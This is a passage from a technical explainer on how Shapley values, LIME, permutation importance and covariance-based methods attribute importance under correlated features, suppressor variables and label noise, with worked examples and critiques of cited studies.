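Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features. Each feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest model detected every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if the five deviating features received the five highest scores. About a quarter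 of the marginal explanations were wrong when the noise was lowest, and two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

The errors arose because mixing two normal cases, one with readings near 0 and one with readings near 1, produces an outlier. The model therefore gave outlier-like outputs even before the software revealed any of the five deviating features, which left less of the output to attribute to those features. The scores correctly summarised the model's outputs on the mixed rows, but explaining why the model flagged a case requires a comparison with normal cases, which the mixed rows did not provide.

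A marginal score can also hide what a model does on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero in the altered network, while its conditional importance was similar in both. The zero correctly reflects that editing the entry for sex no longer affects the prediction, but it does not show that the network treats men and women differently from before, since other features can supply nearly the same information. Kumar and colleagues cite a deliberate version, in which a model discriminates on realistic rows but behaves harmlessly on the artificial rows that Kernel SHAP generates.

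If a model predicts the true probability of each label, its conditional value function equals the probability of the label given only the revealed features. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, where a random forest predicted from ten yes/no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley scores from the forests' accuracies. These scores agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. For a good model, conditional values therefore approximate what one would learn by retraining the model on every subset.

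Chen and colleagues use the search for genes as their example of being true to the data. They trained a Lasso model on their partly synthetic leukaemia data. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so it tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. At each position in the list, ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes behind the artificial drug response than ranking by marginal values.

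The two-feature example shows why this can happen. Suppose training had picked the wrong gene, so that f(x) = x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the marginal scores are (0, 1), so the gene that matters drops off the list. The conditional scores are (0.45, 0.55), which keep it near the top. However, if training had picked the right gene, the conditional scores would be (0.55, 0.45), and the irrelevant gene would also be near the top. Conditional scores therefore help avoid missing a cause, but they also include features that are only correlated with it.

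Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement with ordinary marginal values by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose penalty tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating conditional values for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

With d features there are 2ᵈ possible sets of revealed features, and conditional Shapley values need a distribution of the hidden features for each set. Few real cases match on even a handful of feature values, so analysts have to model these distributions. An error in this second model changes the attributions even if the model being explained is perfect.

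*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) compares several ways to estimate the distribution of the unrevealed features given the revealed ones. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, which gives a formula for every conditional distribution. Another converts each feature to a normal scale by rank before making the same assumption. A third does not assume normality and weights the training cases by how close they are to the explained case on the revealed features. The weighting worked well with few revealed features but poorly with many, because close matches become rare. The paper therefore also tests combinations that use weighting for up to three revealed features and another method for more.

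They tested these methods on ten simulated features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and a boosted-tree model. The mean absolute error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 0.377 with the normal assumption and 0.199 for the best combination. Tree SHAP, a faster program for tree models that was supposed to account for some of the dependence, had an error of 1.181.

Aas and colleagues measured these errors against exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used the same software on linear models but measured errors against the marginal formula βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and found marginal values more accurate. Each group showed that its preferred software computes its preferred quantity, so neither set of simulations helps to choose between conditional and marginal values.

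The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model on 12,696 bank customers to predict mortgage default from 28 features of their account histories, then added up the scores within twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional method and lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP. They trust the conditional result because of their simulations, but a bank would still have to decide what kind of reason it owed this customer before it could explain the prediction.

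Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a feature with an exact copy. If the earlier loan applicant's scores of 12 points for income and 8 for debt are conditional values, adding a second column identical to debt changes them. Income comes first in a third of the orders of the three features, where it adds 8 points. In the other two-thirds, it follows at least one debt column and adds 16. Its score rises to 13.3, and the two debt columns get 3.3 each, or 6.7 together, although the predictions and the information in the data are the same. If one column were a protected attribute and the other a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers depending on which columns they included.

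Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful for a suitable purpose. The calculations above support both sides to some extent. Each score has a definite meaning, but readers can't tell which meaning applies when software just labels the score "importance".

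### Causal and asymmetric values

Neither version takes account of why the features are correlated. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use a third value function,

v(S) = E[f(s, H) | do(S = s)],

where "do" means that somebody sets the revealed features by intervening in the real world. Hidden features respond if the revealed ones cause them, and otherwise stay as they were. Janzing and colleagues also start from an intervention, but on the program's inputs, where no feature can affect another.

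Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values miss indirect effects. In their example, a model uses temperature to predict bicycle rentals on two 13 °C days, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal values explain both predictions in the same way, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal values credit the season for its effect through temperature.

Asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds beyond those causes. This gives up the symmetry property of ordinary Shapley values, under which features with identical contributions receive identical scores.

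The table shows all four versions for the model f(x) = x₁ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The data have the same distribution in every row, and only the reason for the correlation differs.

| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| X₂ causes X₁ | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.1, 0.9) |
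| A hidden variable causes both | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Each causes the other | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |

The third row illustrates Heskes and colleagues' main criticism of asymmetric values. When a hidden variable causes both features, changing X₂ would not affect X₁ or the prediction, yet X₂ still gets 0.45. They also point out that adding a causal arrow of zero strength can change asymmetric values. For example, if a model outputs 1 exactly when two independent fair coin flips differ, each flip scores ¼ whenever the output is 1. Declaring that the first flip precedes the second changes the scores to 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

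Asymmetric and causal Shapley values both require knowledge that the dataset does not contain. According to the manual for *shapr* (2025), a package that computes both, users must supply at least a partial causal ordering of the features and, for causal values, also state which groups of features share hidden causes. Frye, Rowat and Feige computed asymmetric values for census data by assuming only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other features. Sex had a fairly small conditional importance but the largest asymmetric importance, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income.

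*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) applies asymmetric Shapley values to data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer. The paper's model predicts how long patients survive without a relapse, using gene activity, tumour stage, age, sex and the side of the tumour. Its performance score, the C-index, is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The full model scored 0.754 and a model trained without the genes scored 0.731, so by this measure the genes seem to matter little.

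The conditional Shapley method divides the 0.254 by which performance exceeds guessing among the features. Genes received 0.130 and tumour stage 0.091. Van de Wiel and colleagues then required genes to come before tumour stage, because genetic changes probably affect how far a tumour has advanced. This raised the genes' share to 0.173 and lowered tumour stage's share to 0.062. To estimate the conditional distributions, they had to summarise 500 genes in ten components that preserve about half of the variation, but the results were qualitatively the same with twenty.

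The increase from 0.130 to 0.173 comes from the assumed order. The model and the patients stayed the same, so the larger number is not evidence that genes act through tumour stage. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading asymmetric values causally without further assumptions. They did not use causal Shapley values because they could not say whether genes and features such as age are correlated through hidden causes or because they influence each other. For a hospital that already records tumour stage and is deciding whether to pay for gene measurements, the relevant number is still the 0.023 difference between the two trained models.

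### LIME

LIME has a related problem. It draws each numerical feature separately, so it produces copies with unrealistic combinations of values. Salih and colleagues add that a LIME coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, which rarely happens in correlated data.

Unrealistic copies do no harm if the model is linear, because the fitted line reproduces the model's weights, but they can distort the explanation when the model is nonlinear in regions without data. One such model, in the two-feature example with ρ = 0.9, is f(x) = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)³. The typical gap between the features is about 0.45, so the cubic term usually contributes less than 0.1 to a real prediction. If the copies are normally distributed and equally weighted, the coefficients of the fitted line equal the average slopes of f over those copies. The slope for x₂ is −3(x₁ − x₂)², and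 the average of (x₁ − x₂)² is 0.2 in the real data but 2 among independent copies. LIME's coefficient for x₂ would therefore be −6, compared with −0.6 for copies that preserve the correlation. Giving less weight to distant copies reduces the distortion, but the nearby copies still lack the correlation.

### Auditing a model and learning about the data

Marginal values suit an audit of what a program does with its inputs, because a feature that the function ignores always scores zero and the auditor needs no model of how the features depend on one another. A high score may come from the model's behaviour on impossible rows, so the auditor should check it on realistic ones before anyone acts on it. A zero score for a protected attribute is weak evidence of fairness, because other features may stand in for it. An auditor who suspects this should compute conditional values too.

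Conditional Shapley values are the better choice for learning about the data, provided the model predicts well and the estimated distributions are sound. Causal or asymmetric Shapley values can refine them when the causal order of the features is known from other sources, as with age and income.

The analyst can avoid choosing between the marginal and conditional functions when a group of correlated features is independent of all the others, because revealing or hiding the whole group at once makes the two functions equal. In the two-feature example, the pair together scores x₁ under both. Dividing that score between two genes requires one of the assumptions above, and finding out which gene drives the tumour would require an experiment that changes one gene at a time.

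## Features that help only by cancelling noise

A *suppressor* is a feature that is unrelated to the label on its own but improves predictions because a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature. It is the reverse of X₂ in the two-feature example, which predicts the outcome on its own but adds no information once X₁ is known.

The standard example has a label Y, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an independent disturbance D, called the distractor. One feature records the sum of the two, and the other records the distractor alone:

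X₁ = Y + D,  X₂ = D.

Let D be standard normal. The sign of X₁ gives the right label in 84% of cases, while X₂ is independent of the label. The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the distractor and is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so X₂ has as large a weight as X₁. A larger sample would not change these weights, because no other linear model recovers Y exactly. The model could not subtract random error in this way if no second feature recorded it.

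*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a physiological marker that indicates it differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that the model gives sex a large weight may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

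The features need not be strongly correlated for related effects to occur. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of two standardised features with the label, with r₂ the smaller, and let r₁₂ be the correlation between the features. A linguistics paper, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), gives the regression weight of the second feature as

(r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

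With r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.1 and r₁₂ = 0.3, the second feature's weight is −0.09, even though that feature is positively correlated with the label. The variance inflation factor, the usual check for correlated features, is only 1.10. It depends on r₁₂ alone, so it cannot show which weights have changed sign.

### What four methods report for X₂

The gradient of f is always 1 for X₁ and −1 for X₂. Because the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to these values.

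*Permutation importance*, measured by squared error, is twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, which gives 4 for X₁ and 2 for X₂. Shuffling X₂ lowers accuracy from 100% to 76%. This is below the 84% achievable without X₂, because the model now subtracts another case's distractor and so adds noise.

The marginal and conditional versions of *Shapley attributions* divide credit differently. When Y = 1 and D = −1, we have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, and the model predicts 1. The marginal scores are 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so the suppressor gets all the credit. In the conditional version, neither value alone changes the expected prediction, because X₂ is independent of the label and x₁ = 0 is equally likely under both labels. Together they determine the label, so each scores ½. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the marginal scores are 3 and −2, but the conditional scores are close to 1 and 0, because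 x₁ = 3 alone almost determines the label.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general case. Both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only X₁ contains the label. The weights of the best model are then proportional to 1 and −cs₁/s₂. All four methods give X₂, the suppressor, a non-zero score whenever c is not zero. With c = −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the weight of X₂ is about twice that of X₁. However, weights depend on the units of measurement. Permutation importance, which does not depend on them, is always higher for X₁ in this set-up.

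With more features, even permutation importance can rank a suppressor above a feature that contains the signal. The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI* consists of 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The label changes the pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor changes those in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covers the whole image. A good explanation should therefore leave the right half blank. In the heatmaps the paper shows for one dataset, permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which contains the distractor but no signal, much more importance than the lower left, which contains the signal but no distractor.

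Wilming and colleagues scored each heatmap by how often a pixel that depends on the label outranks one that does not, so a random heatmap gets 0.5. LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification. A version of SHAP that allows for correlated features did moderately well. The best methods, which scored close to 1, all used the covariance of the training data.

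### Multiplying the weights by the covariance

One of these methods comes from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. A linear model's weights describe how to extract the label from the features. Multiplying the weights by the features' covariance matrix gives an *activation pattern*, which describes how the label shows up in the features.

In the standard example, X₁ has variance 2, X₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, because they share D. With weights 1 and −1, the multiplication gives

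X₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

X₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The suppressor X₂ has a value of exactly zero in the activation pattern, because each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. Here the output equals Y, which is independent of X₂.

The same fact limits what the method reveals about a model. In a least-squares model, the residuals are uncorrelated with the features, so each feature has the same covariance with the output as with the label. The activation pattern could therefore be computed from the data without training a model. This fact also explains much of the method's success on the benchmark, where the correct pixels are defined as those that covary with the label.

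For other models, the activation pattern does depend on the weights. For example, a poorly trained model f(x) = x₁ ignores X₂, but its activation pattern is 2 for X₁ and 1 for X₂. X₂ therefore scores higher in this model than in the one that needs it, where it scores 0. These scores correctly reflect that the distractor is present in the first model's output and absent from the second's, but they are wrong as a measure of which inputs each model uses.

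### The extension to non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single set of weights to correct, so PatternNet, an early extension, estimates an activation pattern for each node of a neural network and passes these patterns back to the input. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested it alongside other methods on 64 × 64 images that contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noise. When neighbouring pixels shared the same noise, background pixels could act as suppressors, and most methods' heatmaps became less accurate. PatternNet worked well when the blocks had fixed positions but less well when they moved and rotated.

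*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes *PatternLocal*, which corrects the explanation of one prediction at a time. It first uses LIME or a similar method to find a linear function that approximates the model near the case being explained. It then computes the covariance of each feature with the output of that function over real training cases, giving more weight to those near the case being explained. Each feature's score is its covariance divided by the sum of the output's variance and a small constant, which keeps the division stable.

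Their small example has two independent signals, A and B, and a distractor D:

X₁ = A + D,  X₂ = B − D,  X₃ = D.

The label is the sign of AB, where A and B are two signals. Subtracting the suppressor X₃ from X₁ gives A, and adding it to X₂ gives B, so the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers AB. When the signals have values a and b, the slopes of this product with respect to the three features are b, a and a − b. For a = 2 and b = 1, the slopes are 1, 2 and 1, so a gradient explanation gives X₃ as much importance as X₁. Multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the data changes the scores to 1, 2 and 0.

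This calculation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, but the method uses the covariance of nearby cases. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted cases spread about equally in all directions, so the covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. Multiplying by it leaves the slopes almost unchanged, and the suppressor keeps its importance. The correction therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to preserve the correlation between noise and suppressor, but narrow enough for a linear function to approximate the model. In a simulation of the example with 2,500 cases, the average score of X₃ was almost zero.

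Gjølbye and colleagues then compared eleven methods on three of the block tasks. In the linear task, the label depends on whether the image has a T in one corner or an L in another. In the exclusive-or task, every image contains both blocks, each lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match. In the third task, the blocks move and rotate. PatternLocal produced the most accurate heatmaps in the exclusive-or and moving-block tasks, except when the blocks moved in smooth noise, where simple edge detectors that don't use the model did as well or better. In a separate exclusive-or test on 8 × 8 images, PatternLocal's accuracy stayed stable as the share of smooth noise grew, while the other methods became less accurate.

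These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would do in practice. The researchers tuned the methods' settings by comparing heatmaps with the known positions of the blocks, which nobody has for real data. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several other methods had none.

On brain scans with artificial lesions, the results depended on how much of the heatmap counted. One measure was how far importance would have to move to coincide with the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance:

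| Method | Whole heatmap | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 |

Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic, because users often look only at the most important regions. Even in that comparison, 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigned lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied widely between scans. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" is too strong.

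### Must an important feature be associated with the label?

Haufe and colleagues propose a criterion called the *statistical association property*. A method satisfies it if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically dependent on the label. They consider this necessary, but not sufficient, for the common uses of attributions.

One such use is checking a model against expert knowledge. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might then reject a good model because age has a high score. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model may look like discrimination when the model is removing an irrelevant sex difference from another feature. A watermark on an image could also get a high score as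 a suppressor, and *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attributions alone cannot show whether the watermark is a suppressor or a shortcut.

Suppressors also mislead people who want to understand or change the outcome. A scientist may mistake a suppressor for a cause of the disease. In the standard example, the smallest change that brings the case x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 to the decision boundary moves both features to −0.5, but changing the distractor in the real world would not affect the label.

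The obvious objection to giving X₂ a score of zero is that the model does use it. If the instrument that records X₂ failed and returned unrelated values, accuracy would fall to 76%. An engineer would want to know this in advance, but a score of zero would suggest that the instrument could be removed. Haufe and colleagues reply that "use" is unclear here, since the output x₁ − x₂ is statistically independent of X₂. A change in the distractor changes both features and leaves the prediction the same, so altering the entry for X₂ affects the prediction only if X₁ is left alone.

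Both descriptions are correct, so the criterion should apply only to claims about the label. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, and that no single explanation can meet every need. *Scrutinizing XAI* suggests keeping only features that an attribution method scores highly and that are associated with the label.

This filter fails when features matter only in combination. In the earlier example, the label records whether two coin flips differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the label, so the criterion requires a score of zero for both.

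The research group behind the criterion has changed its answer to this problem. *Scrutinizing XAI* calls cases in which such dependencies cancel out "rather irrelevant in practice" and leaves non-linear tasks to later work. *XAI-TRIS* then includes an exclusive-or task and widens the definition to also count a feature as important if it is associated with the label "by construction". All pixels of both blocks therefore count, although each block is equally often light and dark under either label. This conflicts with the earlier definition, because no single pixel is associated with the label, although Clark and colleagues say the two definitions agree. PatternLocal departs from the criterion in the same way. In its small example, X₁ and X₂ are each independent of the label, and the method is right to give them non-zero scores.

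Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that looking at one feature at a time is insufficient. Their example is the product of two independent variables. Each variable is unrelated to the product if both take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, but not if they take the values 0 and 1, as they do in the paper.

One proposed Shapley score uses causal knowledge. It measures how much information a feature gives about the label when someone sets the other features by intervention, rather than just observing them as in ordinary conditional Shapley scores. In the main example, carbohydrates at breakfast and diabetes both raise blood glucose, but breakfast is independent of diabetes. With a glucose reading of 125, the example's formula gives a 96% probability of diabetes after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate and almost zero after one with 100 units. Conditional Shapley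 scores therefore make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and its new score is zero. Information about breakfast still raises the score of glucose, because it makes the reading easier to interpret.

A feature can satisfy the criterion and still get misleading scores, as another simulation shows. A high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, so the feature was associated with the label. But its ordinary Shapley scores suggested that a high index lowers the risk, because glucose and average blood sugar were also features. The causal scores had the right sign.

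The causal score requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and the data may not determine that diagram. Suppose a clerk records a yes/no label but reverses the entry whenever a fair coin lands tails. If yes and no are equally common, the entry and the coin behave exactly like two independent coin flips that jointly cause the label through an exclusive-or. The two processes can't be told apart from the data, however large the sample. When the label is 1, Martin and Haufe's score is ¼ for both features if they cause the label, but ¼ for the entry and 0 for the coin if the coin only scrambled the record.

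## Noise in labels and measurements

Label noise consists of errors or inherent randomness in the recorded outcomes, such as a wrong diagnosis in a patient's file. Measurement error is the difference between a feature's recorded and true values, such as the error in a blood-pressure reading. Random label noise mostly makes importance scores less certain. Random measurement error in a feature can shift importance to a correlated feature, and collecting more cases does not correct this.

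### How label flips weaken the signal

Suppose a clerk reverses each yes/no label with probability ε, whatever the case looks like. If p(x) is the probability that a case with features x truly has the label 1, the probability that its recorded label is 1 is

(1 − ε)p(x) + ε(1 − p(x)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p(x).

If every binary label has the same probability ε of being flipped, differences in label probability between cases are multiplied by 1 − 2ε, as is each feature's covariance with the label. The order of these covariances stays the same until ε reaches 0.5, when the recorded labels no longer depend on the true ones.

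In the two-feature example with a yes/no label, shuffling X₁ lowers the accuracy of the true rule by 50 percentage points if the labels are clean and by 25 points if a quarter of them are wrong. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, splitting on X₁ at zero reduces the Gini index by 0.5(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.5 for clean labels and 0.125 when a quarter are wrong. Wrong labels weaken the signal but don't reduce chance variation between samples, so finding a weak feature takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many cases, or four times as many when 25% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

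*Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (2019) reports simulations of random forests in which permutation importance had trouble separating informative from uninformative features in small samples, especially when the noise was stronger than the signal. The amount of noise mattered less in larger samples.

Even heavy noise can therefore leave the ranking intact. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) studied TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of synthetic tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without retraining. They gave it 6,000 rows with two informative and 14 random features and mislabelled up to 35% of the rows. Predictions remained good, and the informative features still ranked highly in the network's attention weights, which govern how it combines information from different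 columns. This is consistent with the formula. At 35% flips, a feature whose correlation with the correct label is 0.5 still has a correlation of 0.15 with a balanced recorded label, more than ten times the standard error in 6,000 rows.

All of this assumes that the flips are unrelated to the features. Systematically wrong labels can change which features predict the recorded outcome.

### How models fit the flips

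A flexible model can learn both the rule and individual wrong labels. One example is a decision tree that keeps splitting until every group contains only one label. If half the cases have the label 1, the Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0, so the tree's total impurity importance is 0.5 however many labels are wrong. With 25% of labels flipped in the two-feature example, the true rule contributes 0.125 to this total. The other 0.375 comes from splits that separate flipped cases from their neighbours, and many of those splits may use X₂.

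The importance scores describe this tree correctly, because it uses X₂ to reproduce wrong labels. A Shapley attribution for a training case with a flipped label would also correctly credit whichever features isolated that case. But it would be wrong to conclude that X₂ helps predict new cases.

*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how large this effect can be. If every feature is irrelevant and a tree grows until all the labels in each group are the same, the total importance equals the variance of the labels. For trees that stop growing earlier, the total importance that irrelevant features can receive is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest group size the tree allows. Deep trees with small groups are therefore the most misleading, but analysts commonly use them in random forests because they predict well.

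Li and colleagues also rewrote impurity importance in terms of Tree Interpreter, a method that follows a case down a tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average label. A feature's impurity importance equals the average, over the training cases, of its Tree Interpreter contribution multiplied by the label. The same labels are used to build the contributions and to evaluate them, so fitting a flipped label raises the feature's score. To correct this, Li and colleagues average over out-of-bag cases, the ones that a given tree did not train on. The labels of these cases are unrelated to an irrelevant feature's contributions, so its expected score is about zero.

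Large networks can fit wrong labels and still apply the rule behind the correct ones. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. They tracked the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. After 5,000 steps, it began to reproduce the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers correctly.

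Du and colleagues then decoded the model's intermediate layers on the mislabelled sums. At the second of four layers, the decoded digit was correct about half the time and matched the memorised error about 10% of the time. One layer later, these figures were about 0% and 100%. A researcher explaining such a case can therefore describe addition or memorisation, depending on which layer and stage of training they examine.

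Memorisation can also help locate wrong labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) ranks training examples by how much each raises a spectral measure that grows as a network memorises noise. In a test with real annotation errors, mislabelled examples made up 39.7% of the data but 94.4% of the 100 highest-ranked.

### An experiment on 24 datasets

Ayad and colleagues varied both label noise and the correlation between features. Each dataset had two normally distributed features and a label set by one of two logical functions. Under XOR, the label is 1 when exactly one feature is high, so a model needs both features. Under NOT, the function described earlier, the label depends on X₁ alone. They set the correlation to 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. This gave 24 datasets, each with 800 training cases and 200 test cases. They trained decision trees and random forests with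 at most two levels of splits.

The table shows the share of importance that the models gave to X₂ under NOT, where the true rule ignores it.

| Correlation | Tree, 0% flips | Tree, 25% | Tree, 50% | Forest, 0% flips | Forest, 25% | Forest, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
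| 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Flipping a quarter of the labels hardly changed the trees' scores, and it changed the forests' scores much less than a high correlation did. With half the labels flipped, one tree gave all its importance to X₂. The recorded labels no longer depended on either feature, so the tree had split on a chance pattern. It classified 58% of cases correctly, but with eight datasets of pure noise and 200 test cases each, at least one tree would do that well by chance about one time in ten.

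Rescaling exaggerates this result. The two scores always sum to one, so a feature can score 1.00 whether it removes nearly all the impurity or only a tiny amount by chance. The unscaled reductions would have shown that this tree's splits removed almost no impurity.

The researchers then applied six explanation methods to the models: LIME, a related method called local surrogates, three programs that compute Shapley attributions (Kernel, Sampling and Tree SHAP), and Tree Interpreter. Noise and correlation affected LIME and local surrogates least, but these two methods gave X₂ substantial importance even under NOT. Noise affected Tree Interpreter most. The three Shapley programs gave very similar results. Ayad and colleagues recommend avoiding LIME and local surrogates when a dataset contains irrelevant features, avoiding Tree Interpreter when the labels are very noisy, and choosing Sampling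 or Tree SHAP for speed.

They based part of this assessment on a comparison with flawed "ground truth" importance scores. The researchers credit X₂ with ρ under NOT, as described earlier, and they also multiply every score by ε when there is noise. This makes the importance of X₁ 1 without noise, 0.25 at 25% flips and 0.5 at 50% flips, so it doubles between 25% and 50%, even though the labels contain no information at 50%. At that point the score should still be 1 if it is meant to describe the true rule, which flipping labels does not change, or 0 if it is meant to describe the information in the recorded labels.

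Under the formula, a wrong explanation can also score better than the right one. At 25% flips and zero correlation, the ground truth under NOT is (0.25, 0), but the researchers compare it with scores that sum to one. For a tree that uses only X₁, the right explanation, (1, 0), is 0.75 from the ground truth, while an equal split, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.56 away. Rescaling the ground truth to sum to one as well would cancel ε but leave the credit for X₂. Under XOR, the researchers treat both features as necessary at every correlation, although at a correlation of 1 either feature determines the other.

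Rankings of the methods by their distance from this ground truth are therefore unreliable, including the finding that Shapley attributions are furthest from it. The importance shares in the table and the agreement among the Shapley programs don't depend on the ground truth. The criticism of LIME and local surrogates also holds where the tree never splits on X₂, because any credit for X₂ is then wrong about the model. In that setting, local surrogates gave the most similar explanations to similar cases, even though those explanations were wrong. The warning about Tree Interpreter is weaker, because noise changes the trees themselves and a faithful method should then change its output too. With only one dataset per combination of settings, nobody can separate the effect of noise from chance.

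*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by checking only whether a method ranks the features used in a known formula above the others. The team took features from real datasets, generated yes/no labels from such formulas and flipped up to 15% of the labels. Their own method, which refits each tree as a penalised linear model and includes out-of-bag cases, separated the two groups of features better than LIME, Tree SHAP and an earlier impurity-based method. The formulas were mostly sums of single features, which suits a method with a linear component. On real data, however, adding out-of-bag cases alone improved the method's average rank among four competitors from 2.50 to 1.67 when each method kept a tenth of the features.

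### Noisy concept labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "grey back", and then predicts the final label from them. The concepts serve as an explanation built into the model, and label noise can damage it. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 concepts and flipped concept and species labels at the same rate. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 50.4% when 20% of labels were flipped and 4.0% when 40% were. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as flipping both.

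When labels are flipped at the same rate for every concept, rare concepts are harmed most. If 5% of birds have a concept and annotators reverse 40% of the labels, 41% of birds are labeled as having it, and about 93% of those labels are wrong. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts lost much more accuracy than the average. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this group.

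For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, flipping 20% of the labels left the order of the most influential concepts largely unchanged. At 40%, informative concepts lost influence and irrelevant ones gained large weights. Correcting every predicted concept by hand raised species accuracy to 99.8% in the model trained on clean labels, but to only 53.1% in the one trained with 40% flipped. The second stage had therefore learned the wrong weights too, so a user who saw only correct concepts would still be misled about why those concepts indicate a species.

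### Measurement error in the two-feature example

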